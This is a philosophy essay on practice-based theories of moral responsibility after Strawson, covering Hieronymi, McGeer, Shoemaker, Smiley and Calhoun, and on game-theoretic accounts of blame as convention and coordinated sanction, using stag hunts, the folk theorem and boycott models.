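Pamela Hieronymi thinks that readers have neglected this third argument, and in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) she treats it as the centre of the lecture. Many interpreters take Strawson to rely on a psychological incapacity, or on the idea that nobody can assess a whole practice with concepts that the practice supplies. Hieronymi objects that neither reading explains why Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction.

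On Hieronymi's (2024) interpretation in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, "ordinary" relationships are those that are statistically ordinary, and people's demands on one another adjust to what most of them can do. She asks what would happen if everyone had only the self-control, attention and memory that people now have when fairly drunk. People would expect less of each other, rather than spend their lives making allowances as sober people do for drunk friends. Outbursts and forgotten promises would be unremarkable, and nobody would see disrespect in them. A limitation that everyone shared would therefore change what people demand, but give them no reason to stop making demands.

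The same reasoning applies to the drug in the water. People would eventually stop demanding what the drug had made impossible, and they would resent only failures to do what most of them could still do. This is a good answer to the worry about shared incapacity, but the sceptic's main worry is that some people will fail to meet any set of demands, however low, and that if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature guaranteed each failure. Hieronymi replies that people have never exempted anyone on this ground. They exempt a person with a disorder of impulse control because the disorder makes ordinary relationships impossible across some range of behaviour, and determinism does not have that effect.

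Professor Plum is a harder case for her, at least when the neuroscientists press their button. He is capable of ordinary relationships before and after the murder. Strawson mentions people who act under post-hypnotic suggestion, but only in a few sentences, under the heading "He wasn't himself". A defender can say that scientists pressing buttons make Plum's circumstances abnormal. It then seems to follow that if scientists had always produced everyone's decisions this way, people would have no reason to stop resenting one another. Someone who finds that hard to believe probably thinks the button excuses Plum because it took the decision out of his control, as the sceptic says.

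In Hieronymi's account, standards of respect are constituted by people's readiness to react when others violate them, which is a version of the constitutive claim. She argues that any working society must have some system of expectations that people generally meet, but she does not make the explanatory claim, since she says this necessity does not explain the system's nature or origins. She also does not make the justificatory claim because, like Strawson, she thinks the general form of human social life is neither justified nor unjustified.

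Her account also limits the sense in which responsibility could be a convention. A convention needs an alternative that would have worked as well. Hieronymi thinks that a society held together only by surveillance and penalties would not be recognisably human, so people could not have chosen that instead. The details do vary, since one society may expect "please" and "thank you" where another does not, and some may even have different reactive attitudes. Strawson admits that his descriptions probably reflect features of his own culture.

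Hieronymi argues that even if standards adjust to what is usual, people can criticise their society's standards by appealing to ideals such as equality. The critic need not prove that the ideal is correct, because it is enough that it could be. Contempt can therefore still be judged as contempt once it becomes common, since the same act may be respectful by local standards and disrespectful by the standards that equality requires.

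### McGeer's consequentialist reading

McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, defends the second argument, about gains and losses. She notes that it can seem like a "bait and switch", but thinks this impression disappears if Strawson was a consequentialist, someone who judges acts and practices by the good they bring about. She admits that this is a minority reading, but points out that Strawson ends by saying that if we change the optimist's view radically enough, "his view is the right one". He also says that people may have good reason to drop a practice if it turns out not to work. When he accuses the optimist of "one-eyed utilitarianism", McGeer takes him to be objecting to what the optimist's utilitarianism leaves out, not to utilitarianism itself.

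McGeer explains her version by comparing blame to friendship. Friendship makes the world better, but people who calculated the general benefit before each kind act would not be friends. Someone who values friendship for the good it does therefore has reason to think simply as a friend, and to stop doing so only when something is clearly wrong. In an example she borrows from the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett, you would help a friend move to a new apartment but think again if he asked you to help him move a body.

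Blame works in a similar way on her account. Ruth resents Daniel because he betrayed her, and she need not think about improving him. The practice as a whole is worthwhile because it regulates behaviour by treating people as able to understand and meet each other's demands. If Daniel turned out to be delusional, that would be the equivalent of the body, and Ruth would have reason to stop and consider how best to deal with him. McGeer thus justifies the practice by its effects, but leaves Ruth a backward-looking reason for her resentment. Accountability does not depend entirely on social status for McGeer, because she thinks a responsible person must have a real capacity, which she calls co-reactivity. This is the ability to answer other people's reactions in ways that show a grasp of what they demand, for instance by apologising, explaining or becoming indignant in return. McGeer thinks that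 blame also helps to develop it.

This seems to go too far as a reading of Strawson. His remark about dropping practices that don't work concerns particular practices within the framework, and he says that the framework as a whole permits no external justification. A way of punishing thieves may be open to criticism for its results even if the capacity for resentment is not.

Taken as a view in its own right, McGeer's position can better explain what is good about the whole practice than Strawson's can. Whether that answers the pessimist depends on whether it makes sense to ask if the whole practice is fair. McGeer thinks questions of fairness arise within the practice, when people consider excuses and exemptions, and the only question left about the whole is how much good it does. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace, who also develops Strawson's ideas,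 holds that responsibility practices are organised around a commitment to fairness. If he is right, a sceptic can ask from within the practice whether it is fair to hurt people for a bad will they did not give themselves. Strawson can reply that no existing excuse is based on this fact, but it does not follow that people should never add one.

### Shoemaker and the funny

People may resent Daniel because he is blameworthy, or he may be blameworthy because he is a fitting object of resentment. The second idea makes responsibility "response-dependent". Shoemaker, in *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame*, calls it the feature of Strawson's lecture that most people reject, and defends it by comparing blameworthiness with humour. Puns, pratfalls and deadpan remarks seem to share no single feature that makes them all funny, except that they merit amusement.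 Shoemaker thinks that blameworthy acts are similarly varied, and that they are united by meriting anger.

A joke is funny if it merits laughter, whether or not people laugh. A grieving person may fail to laugh at a funny joke, and a drunk may laugh at a dull one. In the same way, Daniel may be blameworthy even if Ruth is too tired to be angry, and her anger may be a mistake if somebody else leaked the news. People can be wrong about blame, even though an act is blameworthy only because of its connection with anger.

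Critics may object that Daniel's act merits anger because he knowingly disregarded Ruth, a fact that does not seem to depend on anybody's emotions. Brink and Nelkin would say that he is blameworthy because he had a fair opportunity to do right. Shoemaker can agree that such facts make anger fitting, and add that they belong together only because humans respond to them with anger. His case is stronger for the variety of small slights than for a deliberate betrayal, where the disregard alone seems to explain the anger. Heyndels and De Mesel also point out, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, that he considers only blameworthiness and anger at what agents do, which leaves out praise and gratitude.

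Shoemaker makes only the constitutive claim. It does not require the other two, just as someone can think that jokes are funny because they amuse people without having any view about what laughter evolved for or whether it does good. Shoemaker's version relies on a shared emotional sensibility and does not need rules like those of a game or an institution. It is uncertain whether Strawson held the constitutive claim. *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'* (2021) argues that the response-dependent reading misinterprets the lecture.

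### Smiley on roles and power

The American political philosopher Marion Smiley defended a more political version of the constitutive claim in *Moral Responsibility and the Boundaries of Community* (1992). She rejects the idea that blameworthiness is a fact about a person's will, independent of social practice. On her pragmatic account, even judgements about who caused a harm depend on what people expect of one another, and these expectations reflect social roles, the distribution of power, and ideas about who belongs to the community. For example, people who consider distant strangers outside their community may not see their failure to help as a cause of the strangers' suffering.

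Ruth lost the project because Daniel told a colleague, the colleague told the manager, and the manager gave it away. She sees Daniel as the one who harmed her, largely because he was her friend and the others were not. An office that expected managers to ignore gossip might hold the manager responsible instead. The example supports Smiley's view about how people select a culprit, but a critic could still reply that Daniel would have been to blame even in an office where nobody noticed.

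Smiley combines the constitutive claim with an explanatory one. She explains why people hold particular individuals responsible, but does not claim that the practice exists because it solves a social problem. On her pragmatist view, if roles and power shape judgements of responsibility, people can argue openly about whether to change them. She thinks that appealing to a supposedly neutral fact about the will conceals this choice.

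### Calhoun on taking responsibility

Most of these accounts begin with somebody doing wrong, but Calhoun (2024), in *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, begins with ordinary life, in which people mostly do what others expect. She treats "responsible person" as a status that adults have by default. Someone who hires a babysitter or sits peacefully on a train does not look for evidence that the people around them are responsible, because evidence is needed only to show that a particular person is not. People keep the status over time, even when they have an excuse for a particular act. They value it, and denying it to them is an insult.

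Calhoun distinguishes three parts of this status. Responsible people are accountable, meaning that they can meet normative expectations, which include rules of etiquette and queueing as well as moral rules. They are also disposed to meet the basic ones, so others can predict that they will. Ruth confided in Daniel because she assumed that he would keep quiet, not because she was ready to resent him if he didn't. Finally, responsible people sometimes take responsibility, which for Calhoun means taking the initiative to do good things that nobody could require of them. If Ruth later loses her job and another friend spends a weekend finding people who might hire her, that friend is responsible in this third sense, which a theory that deals only with liability to blame does not cover.

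The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, in a commentary published with the lectures, doubts that this third part goes beyond compliance. He thinks people already have some duty to promote good ends, so those who take the initiative are doing part of what others expect. The disagreement matters less to Calhoun's main point, that treating people as responsible includes trusting and relying on them as well as blaming them. This helps explain why anyone would want to be a responsible person, which is puzzling if the status only makes one a target for resentment.

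Calhoun's claim is mainly constitutive. She describes what it is to have the status in everyday social life and asks which competences it requires, so the status is not simply whatever others choose to confer. Her account does not rely on an explanation of how the practice arose or justify the practice by its effects. In another commentary, Holroyd asks for more attention to the role of these practices in oppression.

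None of these accounts needs game theory. Strawson sets aside the general causes of the reactive attitudes and relies on the psychological claim that people care what others think of them. McGeer says that blame regulates behaviour because people have this concern, but she does not work out what each person would gain by cooperating or cheating. Heidi Maibom comes closer to game theory in a further commentary on Calhoun's lectures. She agrees that people expect each other to follow basic social norms, but she puts less weight on predicting what others will do and more on having effective strategies for problems of cooperation.

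## Conventions and coordination games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It bears on responsibility mainly through the idea of a convention, which the philosopher David Lewis defined in *Convention* (1969). Lewis was mostly concerned with language, but later philosophers have applied his definition to moral rules. If the definition fits the rules of blame, it makes precise the comparison between holding people responsible and driving on one side of the road.

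In the late 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked Yale students where in New York they would go to meet someone if they had not agreed on a place. A surprisingly large number chose Grand Central Station. Any other place would have worked, as long as the other person went there too. In a coordination problem like this one, each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and more than one stable outcome is possible. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, describes how Lewis built on this result. A place that stands out gives each person some reason to expect the other there, and one successful meeting makes it stand out more the next time. Eventually people who lose each other in New York go to the station because they expect others to go there.

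### Lewis's definition

Lewis defines convention for a group whose members repeatedly face the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if five conditions hold in almost every instance and are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Driving on the left in Britain meets all five.

1. Almost everyone conforms. British drivers keep left.
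2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all prefer any arrangement in which they keep to the same side to one in which they don't.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone does. When the traffic keeps left, you want to keep left yourself, and you want the driver coming towards you to do the same.
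5. There is an incompatible regularity that people would prefer in the same way if almost everyone followed it. If the British drove on the right, each driver would want every other driver on the right.

Since the fourth condition covers other people's behaviour as well as one's own, it helps to explain why people mind when somebody breaks a convention. The fifth rules out regularities that have no workable alternative, such as breathing.

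Some critics find the definition too strict. In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) use a looser one, which requires that people generally conform, expect others to conform, and want to conform if others do. These expectations and preferences must help explain the behaviour, and more than one arrangement must be possible. Their definition does not require nearly universal conformity or matching preferences, and it leaves open whether common knowledge is necessary.

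### Three games

In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), a lecture that summarises his book *Natural Justice*, the economist Ken Binmore uses three simple games to show when people need a convention. The numbers measure how much each player prefers an outcome, whether for selfish or unselfish reasons. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

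| Game | Payoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Driving game | 1 each if both keep to the same side, 0 each if they don't | Both keep left, or both keep right |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0 | Both cheat |
| Stag hunt | 4 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0 | Both cooperate, or both cheat |

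In the driving game, nobody has a reason to cheat. The players only need to know which side of the road to use, and they can learn this from a convention.

To illustrate the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Ruth and Daniel each know one of the other's secrets and would enjoy telling it. If Ruth keeps Daniel's secret, he gets 3 by telling hers and 2 by keeping it. If she tells his, he gets 1 by telling hers and 0 by keeping it. Ruth's payoffs are the same, so each does better by telling whatever the other does, but when both tell they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get if both kept quiet. A convention of keeping secrets could not survive here, because each would prefer to tell even if the other kept quiet. Binmore thinks scholars were wrong to treat this game as the essence of human cooperation, since its conditions are as unfavorable to cooperation as possible.

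The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, comes from a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters agree to catch a stag, which takes both of them, but either may go after a hare instead. Suppose a hunter who goes after the stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 if the other goes after the stag and 2 otherwise. If the chance that the other hunter keeps to the plan is p, going after the stag is worth 4p on average, and going after a hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The stag is the better choice only if p exceeds 2/3. A hunter who thinks the other will probably keep to the plan, but is less than two-thirds sure, does better with the hare.

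Talking doesn't solve this. A hunter gains by persuading his partner to hunt the stag, whatever he plans to do himself. He gets 4 instead of 0 if he hunts the stag, and 3 instead of 2 if he hunts a hare. He would promise to hunt the stag in either case, so his partner learns nothing from the promise. Binmore concludes that people need a good reason to trust one another, and that urging them to be more trusting is a waste of time.

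Neither equilibrium of this stag hunt is a convention by Lewis's strict definition. A hunter who chases hares would prefer the other to hunt the stag alone, because a hare is then worth 3 instead of 2, so hunting hares fails the fourth condition. Hunting stags therefore lacks the alternative regularity that the fifth condition requires. Both equilibria count as conventions under Southwood and Eriksson's looser definition, which is more useful for understanding blame.

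### Repetition and the folk theorem

The prisoner's dilemma changes when the same people play it repeatedly. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel confide in each other every week, and that each values a payoff next week at a fraction d of the same payoff this week. The fraction is small if the person is impatient or the friendship may soon end. Both follow the grim strategy, in which each keeps the other's secrets until the other tells one, and tells all of the other's secrets from then on.

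If Daniel never tells, he gets 2 every week, for a total worth 2/(1 − d). If he tells this week, he gets 3 now and 1 in every later week, for a total worth 3 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d gives 2 for keeping quiet and 3 − 2d for telling, so keeping quiet is at least as good whenever d is 1/2 or more. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) gives the general condition that the one-off gain from cheating must be no larger than d/(1 − d) times the loss in each later round.

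Punishment often doesn't need to be permanent. If d is 0.9, two weeks in which both tell reduce Daniel's payoff by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 at today's value, which is more than the 1 he gains by telling. After that, they can go back to keeping secrets.

The folk theorem generalises this result. It holds that any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if each player gets more on average than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma this lowest payoff is 1, because a player whose partner always cheats can still get 1 by cheating too. The players must also be patient, expect to keep meeting, and be able to see what the others do.

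Many outcomes pass this test. Suppose Daniel tells one of Ruth's secrets every third week and Ruth never tells any of his. She averages 4/3 and he averages 7/3. Both averages are above 1, so this arrangement, like the fair one, can last if both people are patient enough. The theorem therefore accounts for stable exploitation as well as stable cooperation.

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but always telling remains an equilibrium too, so people still have to settle on cooperating. If Ruth and Daniel choose only between the grim strategy and always telling, their repeated dilemma has the structure of a stag hunt. The grim strategy is the better choice only if the chance that the other has adopted it exceeds (1 − d)/d, which is 2/3 when d is 0.6 and 1/4 when d is 0.8.

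### Moral rules as a way of choosing

Binmore (2006) thinks that moral rules evolved to settle which equilibrium people play. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, he describes norms of fairness as a device for selecting one of infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated game that our ancestors played. His examples are small problems, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes, which people solve so easily that they don't notice them.

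In Binmore's view, all fairness norms that work share a deep structure, roughly that of John Rawls's original position, in which people judge a division as if they did not know which share would be theirs. He suggests that this grew out of sharing food, since a forager who may or may not find food has reason to want a rule that is tolerable in both cases. How much weight each person's interests get varies between cultures, as vocabulary does between languages. He also insists that fairness doesn't replace power, and that a fair rule only helps people choose one of the possible balances of power.

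Blame helps keep people at an equilibrium once they have reached it. Diamond traders in Antwerp use the grim strategy and shut out anyone they suspect of misconduct. Friends and neighbours usually impose only tiny penalties, partly because they or a relative may be the next to offend. They greet the offender a little more gruffly or look away a moment sooner, often without anybody noticing the punishment. Binmore reports that hunter-gatherers first laugh at an offender, then refuse to talk to them, and expel them only as a last step.

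This account does not need ultimate responsibility. The penalties work if people's expectations affect what they do, which is possible even if determinism is true. Binmore also denies that any moral certainties exist before society, and basic desert would be one. His position resembles that of the optimists whom P. F. Strawson accused of describing blame as a way of managing people. But Binmore can say that the incentives explain why people are prone to resentment, not what they have in mind when they feel it. In his example, songbirds sing in spring to mark their territories without knowing that this is why they sing. That is a fair answer to Strawson's complaint, but it leaves open the pessimist's question of whether blame is just. Binmore does not try to answer that question, since he says that no one, including him, has a source of moral authority.

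### Lewis's conditions applied to blame

Suppose the people in Ruth's circle resent anyone who passes on a secret, excuse those who did it by accident, and forgive those who apologise. They generally do this and expect it of one another, so the first two conditions hold.

The condition about shared preferences fits less well. Daniel would now like a circle that forgave quickly, while Ruth might prefer a slower one. In Binmore's fourth game, Adam wants to go to a boxing match and Eve to the ballet, but each would rather join the other than go alone. They disagree about which equilibrium is better but still need to coordinate, and Ruth and Daniel are in a similar position. If Ruth thinks an apology settles things after a week and Daniel thinks it settles them at once, he will take her coldness on the third day as a fresh injury, and she will take his cheerfulness as a sign that he didn't mean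 the apology. Both may prefer sharing either rule to following different ones. Before the lunch, when neither knew who would next need forgiving, they might even have agreed on the same rule.

Several features of blame could have been different. A group may or may not accept drunkenness, or pressure from an employer, as an excuse. It may let a victim's sister confront the wrongdoer or leave that to the victim. The usual penalty for leaking a secret may be an awkward week or the end of the friendship. People could live with various answers in each case, as long as they mostly share one. How far real societies differ on these points is an empirical question.

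Other features look fixed. It is hard to imagine a group that resented accidents but not contempt. Such a group would also not cooperate for long, because its penalties would do little to discourage deliberate harm. Resentment itself seems fixed too. If Hieronymi is right that no working society could do without some system of demands and reactions, then having such a system fails Lewis's fifth condition.

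People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it. If nobody else in the office minded leaks, Ruth might hide her resentment and come to think herself too sensitive, but she would probably still feel it. Lewis's conditions therefore fit the customs for expressing blame much better than they fit resentment itself.

### Arbitrary rules

A common objection to treating moral rules as conventions is that they do not seem arbitrary. It makes no moral difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, but a rule against murder has no equally good alternative. Verbeek, who defends a convention-based account of some moral norms, answers that conventions are not entirely contingent. He also distinguishes why an individual should comply with a norm from whether the norm itself can be justified. A driver in Britain has an excellent reason to keep left, whatever the merits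 of the rule. Still, Verbeek concedes that conventionalists face some form of the objection about contingency when they try to justify norms.

Binmore accepts that our norms are contingent and tries to explain why they don't feel that way. He thinks that if humans had come to share food differently, the resulting norms would now seem as well founded as ours do. This is plausible, but it can't show that all norms are equally good, because people would feel equally sure of a good norm and a bad one.

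The objection is strongest against unfair rules of blame. A village might punish a thief's brother instead of the thief. If people care about their brothers, the threat may discourage theft, and the folk theorem allows the practice to be stable. Most people would say that the brother no more deserves this than a red-haired man deserves to be shunned for his hair. Coordination cannot explain that judgement, since the village is already coordinated, so a defender of the practice-based view has to criticize the practice by some other standard, such as the villagers' own ideas of fairness.

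### Conventions and accountability

Lewis thought that every convention is also a socially enforced norm, because people who see someone break it will be surprised, think worse of the person, and respond with reproach, distrust or punishment. If he was right, people who coordinate through a convention also hold one another accountable for following it, but Southwood and Eriksson argue that he was wrong.

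They describe some friends who have lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon. Another place or time would have suited them equally well, and each goes because the others do. These friends had moralistic parents and loathe obligations. They enjoy the lunch only because everybody understands that nobody has to come, and if anyone felt required to be there, they would stop going. The lunch meets Lewis's conditions for a convention, but the friends would not criticise one of their number for staying away.

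Norms can also exist without conventions. In another example from Southwood and Eriksson, people in Moldova generally accept that nobody should urinate in a public swimming pool, and they all know that others accept it. Yet many of them may do it in secret and feel guilty afterwards. Australians could all privately long to go naked on the beach while accepting that one must not. For Southwood and Eriksson, a norm exists in a group when enough members accept a requirement and are ready to criticise those who violate it. They argue that norms chiefly make people accountable to one another by giving them a recognised right to demand things, while conventions chiefly help people predict and fit in with what others do.

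The lunch example seems to refute Lewis's claim, and blame clearly belongs with norms. When Daniel talks, Ruth complains because she thinks she was entitled to his silence, not because she predicted wrongly. Southwood and Eriksson also point out that people especially want such entitlements where their interests conflict, such as when someone would happily leave dirty cups in the office kitchen for others to wash.

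This is less damaging to the practice-based view than it may appear. A norm, in Southwood and Eriksson's sense, is still a fact about what a particular group accepts, so someone can say that accountability depends on a social practice while denying that the practice is a Lewis convention. There is also still a regularity in the swimming-pool case, since the Moldovans regularly condemn anyone they catch. Southwood and Eriksson rightly reject the reply that the real norm is a requirement to condemn, because the Moldovans object to the act itself. But condemning could still be a convention if people condemn partly because they expect others to.

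Norms and conventions often support each other, as Southwood and Eriksson acknowledge. Once a country drives on the left, driving on the right endangers people, so a general norm against endangering people applies. Accountability can also make a convention more stable, because people still care about what others are entitled to expect of them even as their own wishes change from day to day.

### Large groups

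Other critics doubt that the folk theorem describes real societies. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that its equilibria are not dynamically stable in games with several players, so a group may not return to one after a disturbance. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, is persuaded by Gintis's argument that cooperation can collapse when retaliation is even slightly unreliable, for instance because people cannot always see what others did. Hunter-gatherers were often alone in the forest, where someone who found honey could eat some and hide the rest.

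Seabright turns this into a dilemma for Binmore. If foragers watched one another closely enough for self-interest to sustain cooperation, they could have bargained over which equilibrium to adopt, and a sense of justice would have given them no advantage. If they did not, determined cheats would have ruined many of the equilibria that the sense of justice was supposed to help foragers choose among.

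Wolitzky's survey suggests that cooperation is difficult less because of a group's size than because of what its members know. If everyone sees everything, cooperation need not require more patience as the group grows. But in a large group nobody sees everything, and penalties that fall on the whole group then work only if people are implausibly patient. Wolitzky also discusses models in which people meet at random and cooperation can rest on the threat that anyone who meets a cheat will start cheating everyone. Once these models include a little uncertainty about what others are like, cooperation requires penalties aimed at particular individuals, along with a good deal of information and communication. This is a reason for blame to single out the wrongdoer and for gossip to accompany it. Ruth imposes something like an individual penalty when she stops confiding in Daniel but goes on keeping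 other people's secrets.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies to both critics. Somewhat more than half of experimental subjects cooperate when they first play the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks they are following a norm from everyday life, where they meet the same people again. Such a norm must select an equilibrium of real-life games, but it need not fit the laboratory game. He cites fieldwork among the Orma of East Africa, where the researcher's assistants immediately recognised an experiment on contributing to a common fund as *harambee*, their villages' custom of collecting for projects such as schools. He adds that when subjects play this kind of game repeatedly with new partners, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing.

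Gintis explains first-time cooperation differently. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* he holds that evolution made people emotionally disposed to return good for good and harm for harm, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Seabright agrees, and adds that a few people who really feel this way can lead many others to act as if they did, to protect their reputations. This view fits blame better than Binmore's, because it makes responding to past conduct a real motive. But the falling contributions support Binmore's caution about how much the disposition can achieve when nobody can punish a cheat.

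### Conventions that fill gaps

Ferreira (2017), in *Limited Conventions about Morals*, takes a middle view that gives conventions a smaller role. He starts from cases in which people share moral principles that do not settle what each of them should do, and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Customers who agree that everybody should get served fairly still need to know how to arrange this. Queuing works in most shops, but in a crowded bar it may mean never getting a drink. Ferreira argues that a community that repeatedly does as well as its principles allow has a convention in Lewis's sense, if each person's benefit is measured by how far the outcome conforms to their principles. He calls it a limited convention because the principles restrict which solutions are acceptable.

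On this view, conventions settle what counts as a confidence, what form an apology should take, and how long a friend may stay angry before the anger itself becomes wrong, but they do not make it wrong to betray a friend. This removes most of the worry about arbitrariness. It also explains why a foreigner with good principles may still give offence. Ferreira adds that people can take part in their community's moral life by following its conventions without understanding the principles behind them, which seems true of most children and many adults.

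The account then no longer explains where the principles come from. If they are products of a practice, the practice-based view survives, with conventions filling in the details. If they hold regardless of what anyone does, they could include basic desert, so a believer in basic desert can accept that apologies are conventional. They could also include the sceptic's principle that nobody should suffer for what they did not ultimately bring about.

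### Conduct, sanctions and trust

The claim that blame helps people to coordinate may concern their conduct, their sanctions or their trust.

Blame helps people coordinate when it shows them which rules are in force. If Ruth is openly angry when a colleague shares news of a job application, everyone in the office learns that such news is private. When several rules would work, as with whether colleagues may discuss their salaries, settling on one is like settling which side of the road to drive on. But a notice on the wall could convey the same rule, so this function doesn't explain why people get angry or think that anyone deserves their anger.

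Coordinating sanctions is a different problem. If Ruth alone avoids Daniel, he loses one friend and she may look petty. If everyone cools towards him for a while, he loses much more and nobody stands out. Each person's best response may then depend on how many others will join in, as in models of joint punishment. Shared ideas about excuses and what an offence deserves would let people start and stop sanctions together without explicit agreement.

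The stag hunt is a problem of trust, since people must decide whether to rely on someone before they know what that person will do. Suppose that resentment lowers the payoff of a hunter who abandons a partner by 1. Cheating a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 3, and the chance of cooperation needed to make hunting stag worthwhile falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same resentment would cancel the gain from cheating a cooperator, and anything stronger would turn the game into a stag hunt. Some theorists also treat blame as a signal that can show a partner what a promise cannot. In either case, the hunters must expect the resentment beforehand, and a hunter known for letting things pass gives a partner less reason to keep to the plan.

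## Blame as a coordinated sanction

Each friend of Ruth's who becomes colder towards Daniel gives something up, such as his company or an easy week at the office. A friend who expects the others to carry on as usual has little reason to make that sacrifice. Some theorists think blame exists partly to solve this coordination problem.

### Two cafés and a baker

Suppose two café owners, Ana and Ben, buy from the same baker, who has started passing off yesterday's loaves as fresh. If only one of them stops buying for a week, the baker hardly notices. If both stop, he goes back to selling fresh bread. Boycotting lowers an owner's payoff by 1, because the next bakery is further away, and a successful boycott is worth 3 to each of them.

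| | Ben boycotts | Ben keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| Ana boycotts | 2 each | Ana −1, Ben 0 |
| Ana keeps buying | Ana 0, Ben −1 | 0 each |

If p is the chance that Ben joins, boycotting is worth 3p − 1 to Ana on average, and buying as usual is worth 0. She does better by boycotting only if p exceeds 1/3. As in the stag hunt, there are two equilibria, one in which both boycott and one in which both keep buying stale sandwiches.

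Suppose Ana is sure that the baker cheated. She thinks there is an even chance that Ben agrees, since he may blame the weather or the delivery van, and an even chance that he would join a boycott if he did agree. She therefore puts the chance that he joins at 1/4, and she keeps buying. Then the local traders' association announces, at a meeting that both attend, that the baker is to blame. Ana no longer doubts that Ben agrees, so her estimate rises to 1/2 and she joins. Ben can reason in the same way about her. Private letters to each of them would do less, because Ana would not know whether Ben had received one.

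A third café complicates Ana's decision. Suppose any two of the three can make the baker comply, and each of the other two owners joins with probability p. Ana's boycott now changes the result only if exactly one of them joins, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Joining is therefore worthwhile only if 6p(1 − p) exceeds 1, so p must lie between about 0.21 and 0.79. Below that range, she expects the boycott to fail even if she joins, and above it, she expects the boycott to succeed without her. Theorists call this temptation to leave the punishing to others the second-order free-rider problem.

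### A public standard of wrongdoing

The café example assumes that a successful boycott is worth 3 and that everyone means the same thing by cheating. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) drop both assumptions in *What is Law?*, which asks how a community could keep order without enforcement by police or courts. In their model, two buyers trade indefinitely with one seller, paying a fixed price in advance. From time to time the seller gets a chance to save money on a delivery to one of them. Each buyer judges which savings are wrongful by private standards that nobody else can work out. The buyers do not care about each other's welfare.

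Suppose a seller charges each of two buyers 10 for a delivery that costs him 6 to make properly, and everyone values a payoff next week at 0.9 of the same payoff now. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only that buyer stays away the following week, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, so he still gains by cheating. If both buyers stay away, he loses 7.2 in today's terms, which is more than he saved. Hadfield and Weingast give the general condition in a 2011 draft. With a price P and a discount fraction d, a joint boycott is necessary and sufficient to deter cheating when a proper delivery costs between dP/(1 + d) and 2dP/(1 + 2d), or between about 4.7 and 6.4 in this example.

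Neither buyer has an obvious reason to carry out the threat. The cheated buyer cannot get her money back, the other has lost nothing, and a boycott does not by itself make cheating less profitable next time. Hadfield and Weingast solve this by adding an institution, such as a village's elders or a merchants' guild, that publicly classifies disputed deliveries as wrongful or not but has no power to enforce its verdicts. Each buyer estimates how often these verdicts will match her own complaints. If she keeps buying despite a verdict against the seller, the others conclude that she no longer finds the standard worth supporting. They stop expecting boycotts, and the seller cheats whenever he can. She joins a boycott on the other buyer's behalf to prevent this.

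The public standard need not match her own closely. Suppose a good delivery is worth 15 to her, and an undeterred seller would cheat her one week in ten. An ordinary week's trade is then worth 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5, which is what she gives up by boycotting. If the institution condemns a fraction r of the deliveries she considers wrongful, deterrence saves her 1.5r in every later week, worth 13.5r today. If she is sure the other buyer will join the boycott, boycotting is worthwhile when r is above about 0.26. She may therefore have reason to defend a standard that permits almost three-quarters of the deliveries she considers wrongful.

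Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an equilibrium exists, but they do not show that communities will find it. They argue that it requires a standard that is general, stable and open to everyone, because otherwise the buyers could not predict how they would benefit from it. Only a joint boycott deters the seller in their model, so both buyers must take part. They also assume that everyone interprets the standard in the same way. If honest people could interpret it differently, a buyer might miss a boycott because of a misunderstanding, and nobody would know what to conclude from it. This assumption fits Ruth's friends badly because they have no guild to consult.

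### Punishers who wait for company

Biologists and economists have tried to explain how groups punish cheats without any institution. In earlier evolutionary models, punishers attack every cheat they meet, alone if necessary. These punishers do badly while they are rare, because they bear the whole burden themselves. In experiments where subjects cannot coordinate their punishing, it often costs more than the group gains from extra cooperation.

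*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles 2010) models punishers who find out how many others are willing to punish before they act. Groups have eighteen members and last twenty-five rounds on average. At the start, people with an inherited tendency to punish can signal it, and the signal is burdensome enough to deter bluffers. Everyone then decides whether to cooperate, and the punishers act against defectors only if enough others have signalled. Each punisher also loses less when more people punish. In the main version, the loss falls with the square of the number of punishers, so if one person alone would lose 16, four people lose 1 each.

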